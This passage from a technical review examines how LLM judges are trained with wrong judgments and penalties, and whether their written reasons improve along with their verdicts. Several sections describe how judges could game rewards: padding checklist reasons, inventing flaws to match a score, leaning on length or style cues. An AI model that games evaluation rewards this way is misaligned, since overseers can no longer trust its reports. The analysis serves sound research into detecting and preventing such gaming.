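Con-J's rationales had a clearer benefit when the training data contained a misleading cue. Ye and colleagues used pairs of mathematics answers in which the preferred answer was correct and the other was wrong, and added a bias to some of the pairs. For a format bias, GPT-4o rewrote the preferred answer in everyday language and the other in formal mathematical language. For a verbosity bias, it extended the preferred answer with a list repeating the answer's points. The researchers then tested the judges on ordinary pairs and on pairs with the opposite bias.

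On pairs with the opposite bias, Con-J did significantly better than the version without rationales once more than a fifth of the training pairs had the format bias, or more than a third had the verbosity bias. On ordinary pairs, the two versions had similar average accuracy, despite a large difference that isn't visible in the averages. The table gives the results after training with the verbosity bias in every pair.

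| Judge | Preferred answer is longer | Preferred answer is not longer |
|---|---|---|
| With rationales | 68.0% | 58.7% |
| Without rationales | 83.0% | 47.1% |

Writing rationales cut the effect of length from 36 points to 9. The judge without rationales did better when length pointed to the right answer and worse than chance when it didn't.

Both versions were trained on right and wrong judgments, so this experiment shows a benefit of rationales but doesn't measure the benefit of penalties. Much of the protection also seems to have come from the original model. Con-J resisted the format bias better than an evaluator with a scoring head. With a third of the pairs biased, the untrained model was right on 85.6% of the questions where Con-J did better than the scoring head and 49.8% of those where Con-J did worse. When every training pair had the verbosity bias, Con-J's accuracy was close to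 the untrained model's 63.4%. It had resisted most of the bias but had probably learned little about mathematics.

### Pairs that contain only a verdict

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, trained SFR-Judge on 680,000 pairs of three types:

- 70% were full judgments, each with a rationale and a verdict, one right and one wrong.
- 15% were the same judgments with the rationales removed, leaving only the verdicts.
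- 15% were "response deduction" pairs, in which the model reads a correct judgment and tries to reconstruct the answers that it assessed. The original answers are the positive example, and a smaller model's reconstruction is the negative one.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model, wrote 20 judgments per prompt. The researchers used these judgments to train judges with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters, using DPO with an added SFT term. The judges were trained to compare two responses, rate a single response and answer yes-or-no questions about a response. The table shows how the 8-billion-parameter judge performed with parts of the training removed. The last column gives the correlation between its ratings and those of people or GPT-4.

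| Training | Comparisons (% correct) | Yes-or-no questions (% correct) | Ratings (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 82.4 | 0.55 |
| SFT only | 73.2 | 82.8 | 0.66 |
| Without verdict-only pairs | 76.3 | 84.3 | 0.68 |
| Without response deduction | 80.3 | 84.8 | 0.70 |
| Full training | 80.9 | 85.4 | 0.68 |

In comparisons, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) added 1.9 points, and the full training, which includes wrong judgments, added another 7.7. The fully trained 8-billion-parameter judge beat GPT-4o's average of 76.8% on these tasks. In ratings, SFT alone produced nearly all the improvement, perhaps because a judge mainly has to learn how people use the scale.

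Verdict-only pairs made up a small part of the data but added 4.6 points, even though the judge still wrote rationales when tested. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that only a few tokens in a judgment determine the verdict, and the rest of the text dilutes the training signal.

DPO's gradient shows how large this dilution can be. By the end of a full judgment, the rationale has usually settled the verdict. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.99 after a rationale that favours A, the push on A's logit is only 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 times DPO's weight. With the usual starting weight of 0.05, that is 0.0005. In a verdict-only pair, "A" and "B" follow the same prompt, so the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. The push on A's logit is therefore 0.05, a hundred times as strong. DPO also can't lower its loss on such a pair by rewording a rationale.

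What the judge learns from pairs without reasons presumably carries over to full judgments, because the same network reads the two answers in both formats. Almost half of the judge's total gain in comparisons depended on these pairs. When Wang and colleagues told the finished judge to skip the rationale, its accuracy in comparisons fell by less than one point, from 81.0% to 80.1%. The correlation of its ratings fell more, from 0.68 to 0.58. As with Con-J, accuracy in two-way comparisons seems to come mostly from reading the two answers.

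Wang and colleagues also tested the accuracy of the rationales, which they call critiques. GPT-4 split each critique into single statements and checked them. It rated 83% of the statements correct for the smallest judge, 89% for the middle one and 93% for the largest, compared with 83% for critiques written by people. The test did not include the untrained models, so we can't tell whether the penalty improved accuracy. The largest judge started as the same model that had written the training critiques, and it may have written accurate ones before it was trained.

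The researchers did not check whether the training critiques supported their verdicts. They concluded from the high accuracy of the finished judges' critiques that skipping this check had done no harm. However, a critique can consist of true statements and still fail to support its verdict, as some of Con-J's did.

In an earlier experiment, judges also did better when the wrong judgments they trained on came from a larger model. They got 78.8% of comparisons right when trained on wrong judgments from the 70-billion-parameter model, and 77.6% when trained on those from an 8-billion-parameter model. When the order of the answers was swapped, judges trained on the larger model's wrong judgments kept the same verdict 85.9% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the others. The right judgments came from the larger model in both cases, so a difference in style between right and wrong judgments may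 explain the weaker result with the smaller model.

### How far imitation can go

Con-J and SFR-Judge both gained little in comparisons from imitation alone, but another judge gained a lot. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) trained that judge without penalising wrong judgments. For each question, a model wrote one normal answer and one answer to a slightly different question, which served as the worse answer. The judge then sampled 15 judgments of the pair, and the researchers kept one with the right verdict. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the kept judgments, used the fine-tuned model to sample new ones, and repeated the process. The judge's score on RewardBench rose from 75.4 to 83.9 after one round and 88.3 after five.

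Accuracy improved much more on difficult chat questions, from 58.9% to 84.2%, than on reasoning, from 78.5% to 81.0%. In the training pairs, the worse answer did not respond to the question asked, so a judge could often reach the right verdict by checking relevance. Checking relevance probably helps more with judging chat answers than with finding a faulty calculation.

Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared imitation and penalties directly. Their judge, EvalPlanner, first writes a plan for evaluating answers to the question, then carries it out and gives a verdict. They trained several versions on 2,500 mathematics questions and tested them on RewardBench:

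| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) | 84.0 |
| On verdicts alone | 86.2 |
| SFT on right judgments with reasoning | 86.8 |
| SFT, then DPO on right and wrong judgments | 90.5 |

Adding DPO to SFT improved the judge by 3.7 points, while including reasoning in the SFT judgments improved it by only 0.6. The comparison does not include a judge trained with DPO on verdicts alone, so it is unclear whether the gain from DPO depended on the reasoning.

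As Saha and colleagues define EvalPlanner's pairs, the right and wrong judgments share the same plan and differ in how they carry it out. Because the plan follows the same prompt in both judgments, DPO's upward and downward pushes on the plan's probability cancel exactly. The pairs can directly teach the judge to carry out a plan but not to choose a better one, although changes to the network may affect its plans indirectly.

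Fresh samples helped here as they did in mathematics. One round of DPO on 22,000 pairs gave a score of 92.5, while two rounds on the same number of pairs, with new judgments for the second, gave 93.9.

Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Think-J*, used a second model, called a critic, to write the missing half of each pair. The critic is given the opposite of the judge's verdict and writes reasoning to support it, so every question yields one right and one wrong judgment. This also creates a possible shortcut. If the judge is right 80% of the time, the critic writes the wrong judgment in 80% of the pairs, and a model could order those pairs correctly by recognising the critic's style.

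The judge and the critic both first learned from 707 examples with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The table gives RewardBench scores after this stage and after further training on each of two preference datasets.

| Model | After 707 examples | Further SFT on right reasoning | Think-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 76.5 | 72.2 and 74.8 | 81.1 and 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.0 | 79.7 and 79.8 | 82.0 and 85.3 |

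In every case, further imitation of right reasoning lowered the score, while methods that also used wrong judgments raised it. But the last column gives the result of whichever method scored higher, DPO with the critic's examples or GRPO, so it supports learning from wrong judgments in general and doesn't show that the critic's negative examples are good.

The form of the penalty may matter less than having one. *JURIST* used unit tests to label judgments of computer programs, then trained a 14-billion-parameter judge with DPO and two related methods, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single judgments labelled good or bad, without pairing them. ORPO adds a preference term to imitation and needs no reference model. With all the training data weighted equally, the programs chosen by the judge passed the tests on 81.7% of problems with DPO, 83.2% with KTO and 81.7% with ORPO. Choosing at random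 would have scored 76.0% and a perfect judge 87.0%. KTO's lead is only two problems out of 131.

The paper's best judge scored 84.7% after GRPO training. It used a much smaller model and learned how much weight to give each training example, so its score doesn't show that GRPO is better than the other methods.

### Lucky verdicts

When a judge chooses between two answers, labels based on whether its verdict is right reward many lucky guesses. Suppose the judge writes 100 judgments. In 40 it finds the relevant fact and reaches the right verdict. The other 60 are guesses, and 30 of those are right. Labeling by verdict would give 70 positive examples, of which 30 (43%) are guesses, and 30 negative examples, all of which are guesses.

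Imitation alone raises the likelihood of all 70 positives, including the lucky guesses. Adding the negatives offsets some of this. If GRPO treated the 100 judgments as one group, each right judgment would get an advantage of +0.65 and each wrong one −1.53. Sound judgments would then average +0.65 and guesses −0.44, which favours sound judgment on average, although half of the guesses would still earn the same reward as the sound judgments.

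If a developer using DPO pairs right and wrong judgments at random, 43% of the pairs will match a lucky guess with an unlucky one. The judge learns nothing about sound reasoning from these pairs. If the guesses are random, any accidental patterns it learns from them should cancel out over many pairs.

They won't cancel if the guesses follow a surface feature that predicts the label. Suppose the judge picks the longer answer whenever it can't find the relevant fact, and the longer answer is better in 70% of those cases. Then 42 of the 60 guesses are right, so training rewards the length rule 42 times and penalises it 18 times. Sound judgments are still right more often, so the judge should prefer them where it can make them. The length rule is the best one available on the questions where it can't, and training may strengthen it.

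Luck also helps explain why repeated imitation works. If a share s of the judgments is sound and the rest are coin flips, sound judgments make up 2s/(1 + s) of the right ones. Starting from 40%, one round of perfect imitation would raise the sound share to 57%, a second to 73% and a third to 84%. This assumes that the judge can reason soundly about any question if it tries often enough. In the five rounds that Wang and colleagues ran for the Self-Taught Evaluator, nearly all the gain came in the first three, which suggests a limit to what the judge could already do.

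A large share of the right verdicts in real training data may be lucky guesses. If every wrong verdict is an unlucky guess, the lucky share of a judge's right verdicts is (1 − a)/a, where a is its accuracy. For the untrained Con-J, this would be 58% in mathematics and 87% in creative writing. The true shares are probably lower, because some wrong verdicts come from consistent mistakes, which aren't matched by lucky right verdicts.

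The problem is smaller if a judgment counts as right only when the judge picks the correct answer in both orders. A judge that guesses independently each time would then pass a quarter of the time. In the example, 15 of the 60 guesses would pass and make up 27% of the positives. A judge that always picks the longer answer would still pass whenever that answer is correct, because length does not change with the order.

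Guesses are right far less often in open-ended mathematics. If the answer is a whole number below 1,000, a random guess is right about once in a thousand times. The 60 guesses would produce 0.06 right answers on average, and almost all of the positives would come from sound reasoning. Real solutions can still reach the right answer through bad steps, but rarely as often as half the time. Outcome labels are therefore a much better guide to reasoning in mathematics than in judging, even when the judge compares solutions to the same problems.

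GRPO may make this difference larger. According to *JURIST*, the strength of GRPO's learning signal on a question is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a right verdict. The signal peaks at 0.5 when p is 0.5, as it is for a judge that guesses, and falls to 0.3 when p is 0.9. A mathematics problem that a model can only guess at has a p of about 0.001 and a signal of 0.03, so it has little influence on training.

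## Do the judge's reasons improve along with its verdicts?

Con-J's rationales became more accurate with training but supported its verdicts less clearly, though GPT-4o produced most of the ratings behind these findings. A more reliable test compares a judge's reasons with the reasons people gave for the same choice. On this test, rewarding only the verdict can make a judge's reasons worse even as its verdicts improve.

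### Scoring reasons against a human checklist

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which expert annotators explained their preferences in their own words. The researchers, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, took 250 comparisons each from code, science, general conversation and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points and removed duplicates and vague remarks, such as "perfectly helpful". The researchers kept comparisons with three to seven points, 4.4 on average.

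The judge lists five reasons of its own, and a second model compares the two lists. It gives a score s_ij from 0 to 1 for how fully the judge's reason j makes human point i, and a vague reason gets 0. Each reason can count towards only one human point, so a single broad criticism can't match several. Rationale recall is the best total under this rule, divided by the number of human points and averaged over N comparisons:

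$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|R_h^{(k)}|}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}$$

Here R_h is the list of human points and π is a one-to-one pairing between the two lists. Suppose the human points for the pencil problem are "B gets 3 × 24 wrong" and "B reports the wrong total". A judge that writes "B's first step is wrong" and "B has a clear layout" matches one of the two human points, so it scores 0.5.

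In the researchers' main example, a user wants advertisements for something called Tips, with a "count limit" of 100. The annotators preferred answer B. Their four points were that answer A never names the product, uses hashtags and runs past 100 characters, and that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, chose B. The larger model, o3, made three of the four points and scored 75%. The smaller one praised B's emoji, labelled options and heading, which described the advertisements as under 100 characters. It accepted that description and scored zero. Across the benchmark, the two models had similar verdict accuracy, but o3-mini's recall was almost 50% lower.

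Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean only that a judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the phrase usually refers to a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later.

The best of the 19 models tested recalled only about 40% of the human points. The lists may account for some of the shortfall, because matching human reasons is a proxy for sound reasoning. In one case, a user insists that Margaret Thatcher hypnotised "Geoffrey Hurd", a name that probably mixes up two of her ministers, Geoffrey Howe and Douglas Hurd. One annotator pointed out that the first name should be Douglas, but GPT-5 discarded this as extraneous when it made the list. When GPT-5 judged the same pair, one of its reasons was that answer A had overlooked Douglas Hurd, which was a good reason but matched nothing on the list.

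The choice of matching model hardly affects the scores. Two quite different models produced almost identical results (R² = 0.983), although both could make the same mistakes.

### Two rewards, similar verdicts, different reasons

Wang and colleagues then trained judges from two Qwen3 models, one with 14 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, using GRPO. One version of each earned the usual reward of 1 or 0 for the verdict alone. For the other version, they multiplied this reward by a score for the reasons:

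$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k} P@k \cdot I(k)$$

I(k) is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches a human point and 0 otherwise, and P@k is the share of its first k reasons that match. This score, called average precision, is higher when the matching reasons come first. Suppose there are four human points and the judge gives five reasons. If the matches are in positions 1, 2 and 5, the score is (1 + 1 + 0.6)/4 = 0.65. If they are in positions 3, 4 and 5, it is 0.36.

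During training, both versions earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts, but one version's reasons improved while the other's got worse. In the table, "one-sided praise" means a reason that praises one answer without comparing it with the other. JudgeBench is a set of difficult comparisons in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

| Measure | Before training | Outcome-only reward | Combined reward |
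|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale recall, HelpSteer3 | 0.2505 | 0.2108 | 0.3718 |
| Rationale recall, creative writing | 0.2385 | 0.1677 | 0.2526 |
| One-sided praise, share of reasons | 17.76% | 61.97% | 0.05% |
| JudgeBench accuracy, 14B judge | not given | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| JudgeBench accuracy, 30B judge | not given | 75.7% | 82.0% |

Under the outcome-only reward, the judge replaced specific criticisms with remarks such as "Response B is more detailed" or "the code has a logical error", without saying where the error was.

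The JudgeBench results are the most relevant to the two hypotheses about what the contrast teaches. The outcome-only judges did as well on the training data but 6 to 9 points worse on new and harder comparisons, as we would expect if they relied more on surface features. But without scores for the untrained judges, we can't tell whether outcome-only training made the judges worse on these comparisons or just improved them less.

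The difference also affected a chat model that Wang and colleagues trained using each 30B judge to provide the reward. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, a test of open-ended requests, the model's score rose from 41.1% to 62.0% with the outcome-only judge and to 69.1% with the other judge. On the test's hard prompts, it scored 19.1% and 21.2% respectively, with overlapping margins of error.

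### Why cheap reasons survive

An outcome-only reward penalises a rationale only when the verdict is wrong. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), wrong verdicts almost always come with flawed critiques, but right verdicts often do too. The penalty therefore misses flawed reasoning that ends in a right verdict, as in the earlier calculation of lucky verdicts.

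Take the group of eight judgments from the first section, six of which chose the right answer. Suppose that two of the six name some of the faults people found, while the other four only praise the winner. If the combined reward is 0.5 for the first two and 0 for the rest, GRPO assigns these advantages:

| Judgments | Number | Outcome-only reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, some human points | 2 | +0.58 | +1.73 |
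| Right verdict, one-sided praise | 4 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Wrong verdict | 2 | −1.73 | −0.58 |

The combined reward makes one-sided praise a negative example even when the verdict is right.

This explains how praise can persist under outcome-only training, but not why its share more than tripled. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge abandons laborious checking for easier cues that earn a similar reward. But the reward doesn't penalize effort, so praise must also have earned slightly more reward, or occurred alongside something that did.

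One possibility is that praise leaves less doubt about the verdict. Suppose a capable judge can tell which answer is better 80% of the time before it writes any reasons. It keeps this first impression 95% of the time after listing faults in both answers, and 99% of the time after praising one of them. If it changes its mind at random, it is right 77.0% of the time after listing faults and 79.4% after praising, and thousands of training updates could turn that small difference into a habit of praising. If listing faults often corrected a wrong first impression, training would favor listing faults. The outcome may depend on how much the written reasons improve the verdict, and for Con-J and SFR-Judge they added little in two-way comparisons.

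The prompt also tells the judge to think carefully before it lists its reasons. A judge could do its checking during that thinking, and only the final list would get worse. The gap on JudgeBench suggests that more than the list was affected, but the recall scores aren't enough to tell.

Rewarding the reasons alone failed because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. Wang and colleagues report no figures, but the failure is easy to understand, since the reward depends only on how well the list of faults matches. With the same list, the judge gets the same reward whether it picks A or B as the better answer.

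### Can a judge game the checklist?

The matching model gives credit only for specific faults, so vague phrases earn none. However, it receives only the two lists and not the answers, so it can't tell whether the judge verified a fault or guessed it.

The training reward also doesn't discourage guessing. It uses average precision, which doesn't fall when a judge adds a false reason to the end of its list, and Wang and colleagues limited the number of reasons in tests but not in training. Suppose a judge has matched three of four human points with its first five reasons. If its sixth reason matches the last point, the score rises by (4/6)/4, or 0.17. If it doesn't, the score stays the same. A judge could therefore keep adding common faults without lowering its score. Padding can't explain the higher recall in tests that allow only five reasons, but a judge that has learned to guess common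 faults could still do better in those tests.

A sound reason can lower the reward if it is missing from the human list. In one case, GPT-5 gave four reasons, and three of them matched all three human points. The other, a remark about Douglas Hurd, came second, and in training it would have reduced the score from 1 to 0.81.

The near-disappearance of one-sided praise also doesn't show that the judge stopped deciding first and finding reasons afterwards. GPT-5 was told to keep only points about problems and errors when it split up the human explanations. A reason containing only praise could therefore hardly ever match one of those points, even if it was true, so the judge had a strong incentive to stop writing praise.

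On creative writing, where different annotators wrote the human points, the combined reward raised recall by only 0.014 over the untrained judge, compared with 0.121 on HelpSteer3. So much of the HelpSteer3 gain may come from learning what its annotators tend to mention. The clearer benefit on creative writing was avoiding the 0.071 drop that outcome-only training caused.

### An all-or-nothing reward

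*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter reward. The judge earns 1 if its verdict is right and its rationale names the decisive factors from a reference rationale, and 0 otherwise. A checking model picks out those factors, then looks for them in the judge's rationale. It is instructed to accept different wording but reject vague statements.

Results from two existing judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, motivated this work. They were right on 74.7% and 74.1% of HelpSteer3 comparisons, respectively. But 59.0% of RRM-32B's right verdicts came with rationales that missed the decisive factors, against 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues call this share "spurious correctness". When each judge was used to train the same chat model, the reward rose steadily in both runs. But the chat model improved only under Qwen3-14B, and its performance collapsed under RRM-32B.

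They then trained judges of two sizes with each kind of reward and used each judge to train an 8-billion-parameter chat model. Before this training, the chat model averaged 53.9 on eight benchmarks.

| Judge | Verdict accuracy (%) | Right verdicts with wrong reasons (%) | Chat model's average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 72.9 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| 8B, outcome-only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 57.6 |
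| 8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 59.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 74.1 | 40.0 | 59.1 |
| 14B, outcome-only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 61.7 |

The table shows accuracy and reasons scores for HelpSteer3. Outcome-only training made the 14B judge's reasons clearly worse on HelpSteer3 and two other benchmarks. Scores for the 8B judge's reasons changed by no more than about two points in either direction, so outcome labels do not always cause the decline that the Qwen team found.

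R-Align improved both judges' reasons. Its effect on the chat model was positive on average but varied by benchmark. With the 8B judges, R-Align beat outcome-only training on six of the eight benchmarks but did worse on a test of following precise instructions (26.9 against 30.3) and a test of long conversations (51.7 against 55.0).

Across the judges tested, the chat model's average correlated at 0.947 with the share of HelpSteer3 comparisons that a judge got right for the right reasons, and at 0.366 with verdict accuracy alone. With only a handful of judges, a single collapse like RRM-32B's can greatly change these correlations.

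R-Align's weak point is its reference rationales. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, wrote them, in some cases by combining human comments. Most of the training data had only labels, so Gemini was told which answer was better and had to explain why. If it found no important difference, it was instructed to justify the label by tone, brevity or formatting. A wrong label would therefore produce a fluent rationale for the wrong verdict, and R-Align would reward the judge for giving the same rationale.

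Gemini 3 Pro also did the checking in the tests. When it served as a judge itself, its spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 was 5.6%, by far the lowest of any model. It may well reason better than the others, but it was also checking its own rationales against its own reference answers. Lai and colleagues had people repeat its checks on 53 rationales and found close agreement (an F1 score of 0.90). This shows that Gemini can reliably match rationales to the reference, but not that the reference is right. Although vague phrases don't pass the check, a judge could still pass by learning which reasons Gemini tends to give.

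### Giving each word its own credit

Both of these rewards still give every word in a judgment the same credit, a weakness that Hong and colleagues address with self-distillation, in which a model learns from a better-informed version of itself. The judge writes a judgment as usual. The same model then reads the judgment again with the annotator's short explanation, z, added to its prompt, and training moves the judge's prediction for each word towards the informed one:

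$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t, z)\big)\right]$$

Here s_t contains the problem, both answers and the judgment so far. The KL term measures how much the two predictions differ.

Suppose the annotator wrote "B gets 3 × 24 wrong". After "and its first step is", the judge gives "clear" a probability of 0.5, "tidy" 0.3 and "wrong" 0.2. With the explanation in its prompt, it might give them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The loss at this word is 0.86. For words that the explanation doesn't affect, such as "its", the loss is close to zero. Training needs no separate penalty for wrong judgments, because the judge already gives "tidy" a low probability when it has the explanation.

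In real judgments, the words that name and define the judge's criteria made up 16.7% of the text but 44.4% of the total loss. Hong and colleagues argue that some of these words are more useful to train on than others. If an annotator's explanation makes the judge much more certain of one word, such as "Correctness", the judge may just memorise that word, whereas an explanation that makes it less certain teaches it several suitable alternatives. In one judgment of a story, the judge gave "Originality" a probability of 0.83 as its next criterion. After it was shown an annotator's request for facts that readers could verify, the probability spread to words like "Correctness" and "Fidelity". Their method ranks words by how much certainty the explanation adds and trains on only the lowest 30%.

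Selective self-distillation gave a 30-billion-parameter judge an average accuracy of 82.5% on two benchmarks, compared with 80.3% for outcome-only reinforcement learning and 80.2% for self-distillation on every word. Training on a random 30% of the words gave 79.6%, so it matters which words are selected. The selective version's advantage was largest on subjective comparisons. It scored 80.5% on chat, against 74.1% for outcome-only training, but was behind on one of the two mathematics tests, at 84.2% against 87.4%.

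The method could be a poor fit for problems with a definite error. In the pencil example, the explanation makes the model more certain that the next word is "wrong", so the selection would probably discard the word that matters most. But self-distillation on every word did even worse on that mathematics test (81.4%), so the selection alone can't explain the result.

This method has a similar weakness, even though it has no separate checker to fool. The informed version of the model doesn't need to check the multiplication, because the annotator has already supplied the conclusion. The judge could therefore learn to name the expected criterion, or even assert an error, without verifying anything. Hong and colleagues measured verdict accuracy and the variety of criteria the judges used, but not whether the reasons were correct. Their results show that human reasons led to better verdicts, but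 we don't know whether the judges' own reasons improved.

### A verifier for the verifier

A checker can also compare the reasons with the work under judgment. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematical proofs. Its verifier lists a proof's flaws, then scores the proof 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). At first, the verifier's reward depended on its output's format and on how close its score was to an expert's, measured as 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the expert's. A verifier could therefore earn the full reward by giving the right score and inventing the flaws.

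To prevent this, the researchers trained a second model on mathematicians' ratings of the quality of the verifier's analyses. This meta-verifier checks the proof to see whether each reported flaw exists and whether the flaws justify the score. The researchers multiply the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The table applies the published rules to a proof with a true score of 0.5.

| What the verifier writes | Reward for the score alone | Reward with the meta-verifier |
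|---|---|---|
| A real flaw, score 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| An invented flaw, score 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| One real and one invented flaw, score 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No flaws, score 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row shows a gap in the rules. The meta-verifier approves any analysis that reports no flaws, even if the proof has obvious ones, and it ignores praise. Only the reward for the score discourages the verifier from reporting no flaws. This works well for fatally flawed proofs, where reporting no flaws earns nothing, but less well for proofs with minor errors, where it earns half the reward.

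Average precision penalises a judge for missing a point but barely penalises false points at the end of the list. The meta-verifier has almost the opposite weakness, because it penalises false points but leaves missing ones to be caught by the score. A reward that used both checks would be harder to exploit than either alone.

With the meta-verifier in the reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. Reasons and verdicts can therefore improve independently. The meta-verifier also supplied the quality ratings, so some of the rise may come from the judge learning what the meta-verifier accepts. But the meta-verifier sees the proof, and getting an invented flaw past it is much harder than making the flaw sound plausible. Proofs are a favourable case, though, because whether a step follows is a more definite question than whether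 an answer shows enough empathy.

### Checking reasons without a reference

Annotators' explanations are scarce, so *EnGRICH* (2026) turns human critiques into general criteria and applies them to data that has only outcome labels. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested a simpler option, asking a model directly whether a judge's critique is right, and found it 12 to 59 percentage points less accurate than measuring the critique's similarity to human ones.

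Sun and colleagues also do without human reasons, but they divide the question into smaller ones. Besides checking each claim, they score whether the rationale covers the important differences between the answers and whether its claims support the verdict. The overall quality is the geometric mean of the three scores:

$$Q = (S_{\text{sound}} \cdot S_{\text{cover}} \cdot S_{\text{support}})^{1/3}$$

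If all the claims are true and support the verdict but cover only an eighth of what matters, Q is 0.5, while an ordinary average would be 0.71.

They sampled eight judgments of each comparison. When all eight had the right verdict, they paired the judgment with the best reasons and the one with the worst, provided the difference was large enough, and trained on the pair with DPO. Training on outcome labels would have to skip these comparisons. About 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs were of this kind.

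The untrained judge had an average precision of 0.206 on the Qwen team's human checklists. Training raised it to 0.221 without these pairs and to 0.262 with them. The judge never saw human reasons in training, so it can't have learned the annotators' habits from them. But GPT-4o wrote three of the eight judgments, and a smaller model wrote the other five. If GPT-4o's judgments usually scored highest, the judge may partly have learned to write like GPT-4o.

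Another test changes one important fact in an answer and checks whether the judge's rationale changes to match, which is harder to pass by phrasing alone. The Llama judge revised the assessment in its rationale to match the edit in 64.5% of cases before training and 88.9% after. The share of rationales that repeated an outdated claim fell from 34.0% to 11.1%.

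## Does a trained judge hold up when the surface changes?

A sound judge should keep its verdict when only the surface of the answers changes, and change it when a different answer becomes correct.

Either test is easy to pass on its own. In the pencil problem, answer A is right and answer B has the numbered steps. An experimenter could swap the two layouts or move the slip from B to A. The table shows how judges with different habits would respond.

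| Habit | Verdict stays when the layouts are exchanged | Verdict changes when the slip moves |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the multiplication | Always | Always |
| Prefers numbered steps | Never | Never |
| Picks whichever answer comes first | Always | Never |
| Guesses | Half the time | Half the time |

A judge can also be wrong without being biased, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. A judge that accepts "0.11 is greater than 0.9" because it can't compare decimals has made an error, while one that accepts it only after someone adds "undoubtedly" is biased. The benchmark adds 12 such cues, including false citations, flattery and cheerful wording, and measures bias only on pairs that the judge got right beforehand. This rule is sensible, but some of those right verdicts will be lucky guesses, which can change on a second try whatever the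 cue. Running the unaltered pairs twice would show how many changes to expect from chance.

### Two benchmarks and their current scores

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,327 questions in chat, safety, mathematics and code, each with a right and a wrong answer. Every answer is written in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings), which gives nine pairings of a right and a wrong answer per question. In easy pairs the right answer has the more elaborate style, in normal pairs the styles match, and in hard pairs the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

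The best evaluator in 2024 averaged 70.1%, with 89.0% of easy pairs right, 74.7% of normal pairs and 46.6% of hard pairs. Style favours the wrong answer in hard pairs, and there it did worse than guessing. A judge that ignores style should score about the same on easy and hard pairs, so a good score on hard pairs alone is not enough. SOLAR-10.7B scored 69.4% on hard pairs but only 57.5% on easy ones, which suggests it favoured plain answers.

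*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) controls the surface by having one model write both answers. The researchers had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and paired a right answer with a wrong one, which gave 350 pairs. They removed answers that an automatic checker had rejected only for their format, since a judge could spot those without checking the content. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. A judge that guesses independently each time therefore scores about 25%, and one that picks the same answer both times for reasons unrelated to correctness scores about 50%.

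Sun and colleagues used both benchmarks to compare several judges trained with negative examples. Their own "outcome-only" judges were trained on DPO pairs that differ in whether the verdict is right. For the "reasons too" versions, the quality of the rationale also determines which judgments become positive and negative examples.

| Judge | Training | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
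| Con-J, 7B | DPO | 65.6 | 39.1 |
| J1, 8B | Reinforcement learning | 73.4 | 42.0 |
| R-Align, 8B | Reinforcement learning on verdicts and reasons | 72.8 | 48.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT and DPO, outcome-only | 63.3 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT and DPO, reasons too | 67.0 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT and DPO, outcome-only | 73.5 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT and DPO, reasons too | 76.2 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | No special training as a judge | 72.5 | 59.8 |

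Most of the trained judges score below 50% on JudgeBench, so they would have done better by consistently following an irrelevant rule. They probably often change their verdicts when the order of the answers changes. GPT-4o scores highest even though it wrote the answers being judged, which Tan and colleagues expected to make the test harder for it.

Choosing examples by their reasons added about 3 to 4 points on both benchmarks. On JudgeBench, that is only 12 or 13 pairs. The method also changed the judgments used for SFT, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the penalty.

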